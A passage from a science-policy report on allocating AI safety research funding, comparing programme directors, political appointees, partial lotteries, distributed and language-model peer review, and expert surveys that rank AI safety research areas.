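The list also shows how much depends on the people who write it. The staff said that it leaned towards areas their grant evaluators already knew and was not a ranking of what mattered most. They set a high bar for one daggered topic, entirely new approaches to aligning systems much more capable than people, even though they thought it quite possible that none of the existing approaches would be enough. They may have had good reason, since a new approach to a problem that doesn't exist yet is very hard to assess. But programme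 directors are supposed to be better than committees at backing long shots of this kind.

Letting a director choose is practical in a field with few experts, because a funder needs only one capable director and a handful of advisers. The Systemic AI Safety Grants, by contrast, needed more than 150 reviewers. Directors can also move quickly, which helps when the AI systems under study change every few months.

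The disadvantages come from the same source. If one director controls a large share of a small field's money, the field takes on that director's blind spots. A director recruited from an AI company may plan to return there, and one who has never worked in such a company may know less about the newest models. Heilmeier's last question is harder to answer here than in military engineering. An army can test whether a drone flies, but a safety programme may aim to prevent something that has never happened, and if it still hasn't happened five years later, the director can't tell whether the programme helped prevent it.

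### Officials answerable to voters should decide

Bush's plan soon faced this objection. In 1947 President Truman vetoed a bill to create a science foundation because a part-time board of private citizens would have controlled the money and chosen the director. Truman thought this would take control of public spending away from officials accountable to voters. Under the law that passed in 1950, the President appoints the director.

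The argument has returned under President Trump. KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power* reported that in August 2025 the president ordered senior officials not to "routinely defer" to peer reviewers. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a similar rule for all federal grants. Hal Duncan, the nominee for the office's second-highest post, told senators that "the ultimate deciders of these grants will be the political employees at the agencies" (Scholtes, 2026, *OMB nominee touts plan to give Trump appointees power to kill grants*).

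*Science for the People*, an essay in the conservative Claremont Institute's publication *The American Mind*, is the fullest defence of the policy. It calls the goal "civilian control of science", by analogy with civilian control of the armed forces. Generals know more about war than politicians do, but politicians decide which wars to fight. Similarly, the essay argues, scientists know more about science, but they don't know better than others what it is for or how to weigh its likely achievements against its costs and dangers. It adds that, outside one small subfield, no scientist can show rigorously that public money is best spent on the projects he or she favours.

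The essayist also objects to anonymity. Applicants don't know which reviewers rejected their proposals, and voters can't remove those reviewers. An agency head is publicly known, usually needs Senate confirmation and has to answer to the president and Congress. If a programme wastes money, the essayist writes, "we will know who is to blame". The essay quotes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". Jenna's Side's *Groups Seeking Taxpayer Funding May Soon Have to Explain Why*, a newsletter that supports the new rule, more bluntly describes the current decision-makers as an "unelected network of academics, bureaucrats, and grant recipients" who have mostly answered to one another.

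Some supporters add that grantmaking was already political. A budget office spokesman told Nilsen and Freedman that earlier administrations had politicised grants "to promote a far-left agenda". *The Wrong Gatekeeper*, an essay opposing the rule from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, partly agrees. It accepts that peer review is not democracy, and adds that the scientific establishment often treated diversity requirements, for example, as neutral good practice and conservative values as ideology.

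*Science for the People* goes further and claims that peer review produces bad science, because reviewers reward small improvements on the existing consensus. Its evidence is thin. It offers no data for its assertion that every revolutionary advance on fundamental questions came from applied work or from people working without grants. Its main success story is SpaceX, whose government customers do not hand their decisions to expert panels. But those customers include programme officers who manage projects against set goals, so the example supports DARPA's method at least as well as it supports political control.

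The claim about values is much stronger, and it applies to AI safety more than to most fields. Someone has to decide how much to spend on a catastrophe that may never come and how much on harms people suffer now, and whether a government should worry more about terrorists using AI, AI systems that escape control, or unfair decisions on loans and benefits. Technical knowledge helps estimate the probabilities, but it can't settle how much each outcome matters. The complaint about a closed network is also stronger in a small field, where the same few companies, philanthropies and institutes supply the money, the advisers and many of the applicants.

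CSPO objects that none of this makes an appointee competent to judge a virology proposal. The same goes for a proposal on the inner workings of neural networks. CSPO would have scientists judge merit, Congress define the public purposes, and citizens help weigh contested purposes at the level of whole programmes. Otherwise each new administration could use the same veto for its own ends, and research priorities could swing every four years.

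This has already happened to some extent in AI safety. A doctoral student who chose a topic because of NSF's 2023 safety call might not have finished before the agency archived the call. Political control would not remove AI companies' influence. They can lobby ministers and appointees as well as sit on panels, and they may find it easier to persuade one minister than twenty reviewers.

Bloomfield, in a law article, notes that US grant-makers have long governed researchers, for instance by imposing rules on biosafety and the treatment of human subjects. They did this mostly through scientists themselves, under an early Cold War compromise that gave Congress some accountability and researchers some autonomy. A government that wanted voters' priorities to count in AI safety could stay within that compromise by announcing how much money each agenda would get and leaving the choice of projects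 to reviewers. This would be the weak version of the Haldane principle, with ministers' decisions made public.

### No single group should decide

Bush, Heilmeier and the defenders of political control all assume that the right person can pick out the best proposals. Other critics think experts can spot hopeless proposals but cannot reliably rank the good ones, so finding the right person to choose would solve only part of the problem.

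In 2016 the microbiologists Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall proposed a modified lottery, now usually called a partial lottery, in which reviewers weed out the weak applications and the funder draws lots among the rest. They argued that when there is money for only a small share of the good proposals, reviewers have to make finer distinctions than their judgement allows. Results near the cut-off are then already a matter of luck, such as which reviewer happened to read the proposal. This luck is easily mistaken for judgement, and the process leaves room for reviewers to favour famous universities and familiar ideas. In their view, an open draw would lose little in quality, because the ranking it replaced held little information. It would also save reviewers' time and avoid falsely telling the losers that their work was worse.

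Some funders draw lots only among borderline cases. The Alignment Project's panel had 101 shortlisted proposals and money for 60. If it had drawn lots this way, and had agreed on 30 clear winners and 20 clear rejections, the remaining 51 proposals would have entered a draw for the last 30 grants, each with a 59% chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lots for some of its grants since 2013, and the British Academy began doing so for its small grants in 2022.

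Under distributed peer review, everyone who submits a proposal has to rank a few of the others. The astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari proposed it in 2009 for allocating telescope time, which is always oversubscribed. The number of reviewers grows with the number of applications, and a funder no longer has to find experts who aren't applying. Applicants may mark down their rivals, so Merrifield and Saari suggested a small reward for those whose rankings come close to the group's combined ranking. This discourages sabotage, but it also discourages honest but unusual opinions, so the method may favour safe ideas just as panels do.

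Having many independent funders protects against error in a different way. If each funder has a 30% chance of accepting a good but strange idea, a single funder will reject it 70% of the time. With five that decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Polanyi had the related idea that scientists coordinate best when each adjusts to the others' findings and nobody directs the whole.

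The 83% figure holds only if the funders are independent. If all five ask the same adviser, the chance stays close to 30%. AI safety has several funders, including AISI, ARIA, CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and several companies. But many of them pooled funds in the Alignment Project, although each could still score proposals by its own criteria, and they draw on a small circle of people. Yoshua Bengio, for example, advises the Alignment Project, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and became scientific director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. He is an obvious choice for each role, but this kind of overlap can leave a field with fewer independent opinions than its number of funders suggests.

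More funders also give a bad idea more chances to be funded, since a fifth may still accept a project that four cautious funders have refused. In most sciences that only wastes money, but some safety research, such as work on new ways to make models misbehave, could help an attacker if published carelessly. CSPO raises a further worry about private funders, that large-scale philanthropy can start to resemble "government without elections".

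Lotteries and review by applicants would suit AI safety in one respect, because they need fewer outside experts. Applicants who work at universities would do much of the judging, and company employees would have less of a say unless they applied too. But neither method settles how much money each agenda should get. If 40 interpretability proposals and 10 resilience proposals pass the first review and go into one draw, interpretability will get about four-fifths of the grants because more people work on it. To avoid that, somebody has to set up a separate pool for each agenda and decide its size.

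Funders that doubt fine rankings have alternatives to a lottery. NIH institutes used to set a "payline", a score at which funding normally stopped, but NIH stopped relying on paylines in November 2025. According to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), the agency proposed in August 2026 to report peer review results in only three broad categories. Fang and Casadevall might approve of the broader categories. But without a lottery, officials would choose among all the proposals in the top category, so a reform resembling theirs would give more power to the people *Science for the People* wants in charge. The essayist would also be happy to abolish project grants and pay curious people full salaries for half-time jobs, which would leave no proposals to rank.

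Funders could also test the methods against one another. According to FedScoop, NSF told applicants in August 2026 that its new calls would allow "structured experiments" in how it supports research. The agency has not tied these experiments to lotteries or to AI safety.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on how accurate expert judgement is. If panels can tell a very good proposal from a good one, a lottery discards useful information. If they can only identify weak proposals, Bush's committees still have a role, but a smaller one. Experts may also be worse at comparing whole agendas than single projects, because they have fewer past results to learn from.

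Good judgement is not enough if the advisers' aims differ from the funder's. An adviser may favour a former student, an employer or their own kind of research. Programme directors and political appointees have interests too, so the choice between these groups depends on how far each group's interests differ from the funder's and how easily those interests can be checked.

Even honest and capable people can fail to coordinate. Members of a committee may each know something important but never combine what they know, and separate funders may all back one popular agenda while each assumes that somebody else is paying for the other agendas. Supporters of programme directors expect one person with a plan to do better. Those who prefer many funders accept some duplication to avoid depending on that person.

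Another consideration is accountability, the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Scientists usually answer to their peers, programme directors to the head of their agency, and appointees to a president or minister whom voters can remove. No one has to explain each result of a lottery, but someone still has to defend the decision to hold one and the amount of money it distributes.

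## How well expert panels judge proposals

Researchers test grant reviewers in two main ways. They give the same proposal to several reviewers and see whether the scores match, or they follow funded projects for years and see whether the proposals with better scores led to better work. AISI has not published its reviewers' scores, so nearly all the evidence comes from medicine and from general science funders.

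### Whether reviewers agree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They compared the scores and written comments of reviewers who had read the same application and found no agreement in either. The result seemed to depend more on who read an application than on what the applicant proposed.

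Part of the problem was how reviewers turned comments into scores. Each reviewer was fairly consistent, but one of the researchers told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that reviewers converted weaknesses into scores differently. One reviewer might list five weaknesses and still call a proposal excellent, while another might list two and call it mediocre. If that were the whole problem, a funder could fix it by raising harsh reviewers' scores and lowering lenient reviewers' scores.

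A much larger study suggests that this would barely help. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected nearly 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed the roughly 89,000 that were complete and comparable. They estimated inter-rater reliability, which here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from other things, such as who reviewed them. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually call 0.75 or more "good".

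| Funder | Reviews per application | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

Reviewers' scores for the same application were fairly close, with a typical score 0.57 points from the application's average on a seven-point scale. But the applications' averages were also close together, so small differences between reviewers were enough to change the ranking. Foundation Dam had the least disagreement of the four funders and also the lowest reliability, because its reviewers gave nearly every application a similar score. A funder with a strong set of applicants can have the same problem, since its reviewers may all agree that the proposals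 are good but be unable to rank them reliably.

Adjusting every score for the reviewer's general harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, perhaps because experts notice more points to dispute, or because funders send them the hardest cases. More thorough reviewing was associated with 6% less disagreement. Most of the disagreement came from how individual reviewers responded to particular proposals, and Hesselberg and colleagues expect only modest gains even from clearer criteria and more structured forms.

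Reviewers agree more easily about weak proposals. Gallo and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, checked whether pairs of reviewers put the same application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. Pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. The scale explains some of the gap. Fundable scores ran from 1.0 to 1.9 and unfundable ones from 2.0 to 5.0, so two reviewers a full point apart could both rate a proposal unfundable but could never both rate it fundable. Agreement about weak proposals is still useful to a funder, which mostly needs to know which side of the line a proposal belongs on.

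Reviewers agree much more in some schemes. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement among experts assessing applications to a large EU research scheme. They thought the high quality of the applications might partly explain this. If so, the result resembles Foundation Dam's, and high agreement need not mean that the reviewers could tell the applications apart.

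*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) summarises two studies of how such disagreement affects awards. Graves and colleagues resampled the scores that Australian reviewers had given 2,705 applications to simulate different reviewers, and found that 59% of the 620 funded applications would sometimes have been rejected. Mayo and colleagues found that even a competition's strongest application would have been rejected in 9% to 35% of cases if a different pair of reviewers had judged it.

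### What averaging can fix

The usual remedy is to ask more reviewers and take the average, because individual quirks partly cancel out. Statisticians predict the gain with the Spearman–Brown formula. If one score has reliability r, the average of k independent scores has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is 0.2, roughly what the Norwegian data show, reliability is 0.43 with three reviewers (0.6 / 1.4), 0.67 with eight, 0.75 with twelve and 0.80 with sixteen. Going from one reviewer to three therefore adds 0.23, more than doubling the reliability, while going from twelve to sixteen adds only 0.05.

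In December 2025, NSF cut its minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and made panels optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. By the same formula, with r at 0.2, the reliability for a proposal that gets only the minimum number of reviews would fall from 0.43 to 0.33.

All of this assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If reviewers trained in the same places, read the same papers and share the same doubts about an unfamiliar method, they will tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging leaves in place. When the errors of any two reviewers correlate at ρ, a panel of k reviewers carries as much information as

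k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Eight reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 therefore do the work of 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8 reviewers. A hundred of them would still not do the work of two.

Shared errors also make a panel look better than it is. Suppose true quality accounts for one unit of the variance in each score and error for four, so a fifth of the variance reflects quality. If the reviewers share half of that error, any two scores have three of their five units in common, and their correlation is 0.6. A funder that measured agreement would consider this a good result. Yet only 31% of the variance in the average of eight such scores would reflect quality, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Although reliability studies can show that reviewers are inconsistent, they can't show that consistent reviewers are right.

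AI safety is a small field, so a panel can have this problem even when its members come from a dozen institutions.

### Whether discussion helps

Many funders have reviewers discuss proposals before settling on a score. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported how discussion changed agreement among reviewers in the recreated NIH process, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, slightly worse than chance. Panel members had persuaded one another, but the view they settled on depended on the panel.

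Wang describes other studies with similar findings. Fogelholm and colleagues had two panels score the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after their meetings agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. Carpenter and colleagues found that discussion moved roughly one application in ten across a hypothetical funding line, more often down than up. So meetings change results, but there is little sign that they make the results more repeatable. Hesselberg and colleagues add that members may come to agree because they defer to a senior colleague or to whoever spoke first.

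*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared human scores on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. Outside reviewers' scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with one another, while panel members' scores, given before the meeting, had an average correlation of 0.38. Some of the panel members' extra agreement must come from having already seen the outside reviewers' scores and comments. They may also have learned to use the scale in the same way by scoring many proposals each.

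Meetings have uses that these studies don't measure, such as letting a member point out that a reviewer has misread the budget. But a funder that wants more accurate scores would probably do better to use the meeting time for additional independent reviews.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers could disagree a great deal and still be right on average. Researchers have tested whether they are by comparing scores with what projects later produced, usually measured in papers and citations.

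The best-known evidence for peer review comes from *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), which followed more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among funded projects, those with a score one standard deviation worse earned 15% fewer citations on average. They also led to 14% fewer follow-up patents and produced 19% fewer papers with a high impact. The association held after the study controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution, career stage and degrees. Reviewers therefore seemed to learn something from the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

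Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. The original set included many grants that scored worse than the 40th percentile, which NIH would hardly ever fund today. Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 grants in the best 20%, the range in which NIH now chooses what to fund. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity.

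They also tested how well the score separated the more cited half of these grants from the less cited half. If one grant is picked at random from each half, the more cited one will have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants in the best two percentiles earned significantly more citations than the rest, but from the third percentile to the twentieth, scores did very little to predict citations. Even among the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score, 17% produced no citations.

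The two findings are compatible. Li and Agha showed that reviewers can separate strong proposals from mediocre ones across a wide range of quality, while Fang and colleagues showed that reviewers have little ability to distinguish among proposals in the narrow band of strong ones. Funders that can afford only one application in ten have to choose within that band.

The 1% figure may understate how useful scores are. In the reanalysis, each percentile point of improvement went with about 9.6 more citations on average. A ten-point improvement would therefore go with about 96 more, which is a lot when half of the grants had fewer than 128. Citations vary so much that a score barely helps predict how many a single grant will produce, but a funder with thousands of grants could still gain from a small average difference. Fang and colleagues suspect that some of the slope is an artefact, because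 citation counts roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the scores of funded grants were improving. The few grants with the very best scores probably account for some of the rest. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) suggests that even these grants' results may partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists can attract both good scores and citations. Li and Agha's controls reduce that worry but can't remove it.

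A deeper difficulty is that nobody can count the results of projects that never happened. Wang cites a rare case that comes close, in which a US stimulus law briefly let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a part of NIH, fund 165 grants that ranked too low for normal funding. Their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had met the usual standard. The samples are too small to prove that the two groups were equal, but the funding cutoff clearly did not separate good science from bad.

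Other studies find anywhere from no link to a moderate one between reviewers' judgments and project outcomes. Guthrie and colleagues reviewed 105 of these studies. According to Wang, they concluded that reviewers' judgments are weak predictors of how well a project will do, and that the best-established effect of peer review is to disadvantage innovative proposals. The second conclusion should concern a funder such as AISI, which made innovation one of its criteria.

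### Lotteries and how to run one

The simplest partial lottery draws lots among all the proposals that meet a minimum standard. The Swiss National Science Foundation keeps more of the reviewers' information:

1. Estimate the quality of each proposal from its scores, along with a range that allows for the reviewers' errors.
2. Rank the proposals by estimate and find the last one the budget would cover. Its estimate is the provisional funding line.
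3. Fund every proposal whose whole range lies above the line, and reject every one whose whole range lies below it.
4. Share out the remaining grants by lot among the proposals whose ranges include the line.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, object that a simple lottery among proposals that might meet a minimum standard can fund one proposal and reject another that is clearly better. Suppose there is money for one grant and the minimum score is 3 out of 10. Reviewers' scores put proposal A between 6 and 9, B between 5 and 8, and C between 2 and 4. C might meet the minimum, so it stays in the draw and has a one-in-three chance of winning the grant, even though its highest score is below the lowest score of either A or B.

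The Swiss procedure avoids this, because two ranges that include the same line must overlap, so neither proposal clearly beats the other. Goldberg and colleagues object that the procedure can be unstable, so that a slight change in the estimates greatly changes a proposal's chances. They also raise a more basic objection, proving that if a funder trusts a statistical model of its reviewers' errors, as the Swiss method requires, some fixed way of choosing will always do at least as well on average as a draw.

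Randomness therefore needs a different justification. Theirs is that funders often can't put trustworthy probabilities on quality at all, and may know only that A lies somewhere in one range and B somewhere in another. Their method, MERIT, sets the odds to maximise the expected number of truly top proposals among the winners under the least favourable ranking that the ranges allow. It also requires that whenever a proposal wins, any proposal whose range lies wholly above its range wins too. In the example, A and B would each get a 50% chance and C none.

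In simulations based on data from the Swiss foundation and two AI conferences, MERIT did about as well as existing methods under the usual model of reviewer error and better in the worst case. It processed more than 10,000 proposals in under five minutes on a laptop. However, funders still have to decide how to set the ranges. If a funder uses the lowest and highest scores, one eccentric reviewer can widen a range enough to put a poor proposal into the draw or deny an excellent one its guaranteed place.

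NIH has proposed broad categories that would blur the ranking without adding a random draw. NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) proposes calling the top 25% of applications "Most Competitive" and the next 25% "Competitive". Panels would score as before, but applicants, staff and advisory councils would no longer see the overall number. Fang and colleagues' results support most of this change, since staff would stop reading meaning into the difference between the 8th and 14th percentiles. But the results also suggest that the categories would hide the one distinction at the top that did predict something, between the best two percentiles and the rest.

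### Letting applicants do the reviewing

Distributed peer review, in which applicants score each other's proposals, would provide enough reviewers for even a large funding round. If each of the 800 applicants to the Alignment Project had read ten expressions of interest of at most 1,200 words each, every proposal would have received ten scores. If a single score has a reliability of 0.2, the average of ten scores has a reliability of 0.71 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Each applicant would have had up to 12,000 words to read, which is about a day's work.

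When applicants review each other's proposals, they may be tempted to mark down rivals, and some would lack the knowledge to judge a proposal from another discipline. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, has tried this method in parallel with its ordinary review. A parallel trial can show whether the two methods pick the same proposals, but two ordinary panels would also pick different winners, so the foundation also needs to know how often two panels agree. If applicants and a panel agree about as often as two panels do, the funder loses little by letting applicants decide. If they agree less often, the trial can't show which of them was wrong unless the foundation funds both sets of projects and follows them for years.

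### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets a reviewer fund one proposal against the rest of the panel. It is meant to help divisive proposals, which lose out when scores are averaged. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers such a vote in one programme since 2017. The White House's 2026 science report recommends testing the idea, according to AERA's summary. NSF's budget request for 2027 proposes trials.

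Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets with data from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that publishes reviewers' scores for accepted and rejected papers. Wang asked which of 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 the conference should have added if it had had room for 10% more. One rule picked papers with a single unusually enthusiastic reviewer, as a golden ticket would. Another picked the rejected papers with the highest average scores.

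The runners-up later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations, on average, than the papers with one strong supporter (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The papers with one strong supporter did about as well as papers drawn at random, so a single enthusiastic reviewer's score carried little information beyond its contribution to the average.

The study covers papers, not grant proposals, and Wang could confirm later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers. Reviewers might also think harder about using a single golden ticket than about entering a score, and the scores can't capture that difference. A bigger limitation is the use of an average percentile. Supporters of golden tickets hope for an occasional enormous success and expect most of the chosen projects to fail, so the average could be poor even if the method did what they wanted. They now have to show that it produces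 those successes.

The result doesn't much weaken the case for programme directors, because they do more than side with the most enthusiastic reviewer. Wang cites Goldstein and Kearney's work on ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy technology, where directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about. Those projects performed no worse in the short term.

### Language models as reviewers

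Thelwall and colleagues collected the UK scores to compare them with scores from AI systems. They gave six language models the parts of each application describing its aims and methods, along with the councils' criteria. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with differently worded instructions, and the researchers averaged the results.

The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, slightly below the 0.24 between reviewers, so on this test it was almost as good as one more outside reviewer. It did worse with the panel members who scored the shortlist, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.38 among the members themselves. The model was at a disadvantage in that comparison because it had not seen the reviews that the panel members had read, or the sections on the team and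 the budget.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested language models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The correlation between the models' assessments and the experts' averaged 0.22. The highest correlation, 0.33, came from a model that read only titles and summaries, and it fell to 0.24 when the same model read the full text. This suggests that the model may have been responding to topics and methods that reviewers tend to like, rather than following the argument.

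Both studies used models small enough to run on a funder's own secure computers, because grant applications are confidential. The strongest models available in late 2026 are far more capable, so these figures are best read as a minimum. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses language models for triage. It sends the lowest-scoring proposals to two human experts for a quick check and rejects a proposal without full review only if both also find it weak.

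A funder that reviews a proposal ten times with the same language model gets ten reviews with the same blind spots. If several funders use that model, an applicant whose proposal it scores wrongly will face the same error at each of them. Applicants could also learn to write proposals that the model scores highly. In AI safety, a company's model might be used to score proposals for research into faults in that company's products.

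### What reviewing costs

Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed people involved in four UK grant and fellowship schemes and estimated the cost of their time. The whole process cost 13% of the money awarded, and applicants bore 89% of that cost. Only 11% of those surveyed replied, so the exact figures are uncertain. But an Australian study put applicants' costs alone at 14% of the money awarded, and estimates for a New Zealand fund range from 20% to 35%.

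Losing applicants spend most of the time that goes into a funding competition. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* that one proposal takes 25 to 50 days to write. At success rates of 10% to 25%, researchers spend 100 to 500 days writing proposals for each project funded. Some of that work helps them think, but few would choose to do so much of it.

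Schweiger and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that reviewing makes up about 10% of the total cost of awarding grants. In the UK, where the total cost is 13% of the money awarded, reviewing would come to 1.3%. Going from three reviewers to twelve would cost roughly another 4% of the money awarded. If a single score has a reliability of 0.2, the change would raise the reliability of the average score from 0.43 to 0.75. The main obstacle is finding enough reviewers. Sandström and Thelwall were told that nine out of ten requests to review for UKRI are refused. At that rate, a funder would have to ask about 120 people to get twelve reviews of one proposal.

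On these figures, a lottery would save the panel some hours but leave nearly all of the work in place if applicants still had to write a full proposal to enter. Shorter applications would save far more, so AISI's short first stage was a good design in this respect. Suppose an expression of interest took three days and a full application twenty. The 800 first-stage and 101 full applications would then have taken about 4,400 days of work, or 74 days per grant. If all 800 teams had written full applications, the work would have come to 267 days per grant.

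### What carries over to AI safety

Reviewers almost certainly disagree about AI safety proposals too, since they disagree in medicine, social science, engineering and AI conferences, under very different scoring systems. AI safety also has no long record of successes and failures that might teach its reviewers to agree. As in other fields, reviewers can probably spot poor proposals, at least those with faults such as an impossible timetable or an experiment that could not answer the question it was designed for.

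In the first cut for the Alignment Project, AISI staff kept about 13% of the applications, which put the cutoff well inside the range where Fang and colleagues found that scores predicted little. Some of the 700 or so rejected proposals were surely poor or ineligible. But if alignment is like medicine in this respect, the best of them were about as promising as the weakest on the shortlist. AISI could have chosen by lottery among the proposals near the cutoff, which would have created a fair comparison group for anyone who later wanted to check how well its staff had chosen.

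Studies of how well reviewers predict success are harder to apply to AI safety, because nearly all of them measure success by citations. A safety project may succeed by persuading one company to abandon a risky training method, even if it produces no paper or one that is rarely cited, and a widely cited paper may make no system safer. A funder has to define success before it can learn whether its reviewers predict it, perhaps by asking independent experts five years later which projects had changed what developers do. This also relies on expert judgment, but judging finished work is easier than judging a plan.

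AISI could close other gaps at little cost. It could publish anonymous scores, which would let outsiders calculate the reliability of AI safety reviews for the first time. It could also send 50 proposals from its next large round to a second panel and report how many winners changed. Hesselberg and colleagues call this the most direct test of a panel but say it is usually too expensive. For 50 short proposals, the extra cost should be modest if AISI can find the reviewers.

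Finding out which method leads to better research would take far more grants than any AI safety funder makes. If two methods differed by 7.75 percentile points, as Wang's two rules did, a trial would need around 220 grants under each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, because percentiles have a standard deviation of about 29 points. The Alignment Project made 60 grants in total.

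NSF is large enough to run such a trial. In August 2026 it announced structured experiments and said it would "rigorously assess" whether changes in proposal design, award length, review methods and funding speed improve the quality and ambition of the results, and would expand the ones that work. A month later it announced an Office of Metascience, which will evaluate new initiatives. The experiments will be most useful if NSF assigns proposals to review methods at random, since otherwise the bolder applicants may choose the newer schemes, and if it decides in advance how it will judge the results. Even a well-run trial would compare ways of choosing projects within a call, and a funder would still have to decide how much money each research agenda should get.

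## Ranking whole research agendas: surveys and consensus reports

Specialists have tried to compare whole research agendas as well as single proposals. In 2025, one group used a questionnaire to score more than a hundred research areas, and another, meeting in Singapore, agreed on a list of priorities. In 2026, a third group scored security projects at a workshop. A government could start from any of these instead of setting priorities by instinct.

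Exercises like these draw on three criteria that philanthropic funders often use. Importance is how much good solving a problem would do. Tractability is how much progress extra money or effort would bring. Neglectedness is how little other people are doing about the problem, which matters because the first researchers to work on it usually do the easiest and most useful work. A funder needs all three criteria because a serious problem may be impossible to make progress on or may already have plenty of well-funded researchers.

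### Scoring 105 areas by questionnaire

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, a label that covers most of technical AI safety. Several of them work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They divided the field into 105 areas, starting from a published review of open problems and revising their list after talking to about 15 experts. They left out governance and social research, which excluded most of what AISI calls systemic safety.

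Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written the papers they cited as examples of each area. Only 53 took part. These respondents picked the categories they knew and marked each area in them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

- Importance: resolving the area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
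- Tractability: about $10 million of additional, targeted money over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied an area's average importance by its average tractability to get its "promise", which could reach 25. They did not score neglectedness. The word "additional" partly accounts for it, since a respondent who knew that an area already had plenty of money should have expected less from another $10 million. But respondents would have needed to know how much others were spending, and few people know that.

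The table shows the six areas with the most promise, followed by two that respondents thought important but hard.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
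| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Uncovering hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 6–7 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

Practical testing and monitoring ranked highest. Work on the risks of many AI agents interacting also ranked high, and the mathematical theory of how neural networks learn ranked last.

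The areas that respondents considered important but hard were mostly in security engineering, such as preventing model theft or checking that nobody has tampered with a model's hardware and software. Controlling access to models and testing for deception got equal importance ratings from their respective raters, but testing for deception ranked third and controlling access ranked 44th. The gap arises because the survey asked about tractability given $10 million, so a low score can mean either that a problem is hopeless or that $10 million is too little to make a start. O'Brien and colleagues favoured the second reading and recommended larger programmes lasting two to five years. A funder that relied only on the promise scores would not reach these areas.

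The top scores depend on very few raters. On average, 5.2 people assessed each area, but only three rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its promise score would have dropped from 21.25 to 18.42 and it would have come sixth. Sixteen people rated the work on uncovering hidden abilities, and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area. That result is probably the most reliable in the survey, although the area came sixth.

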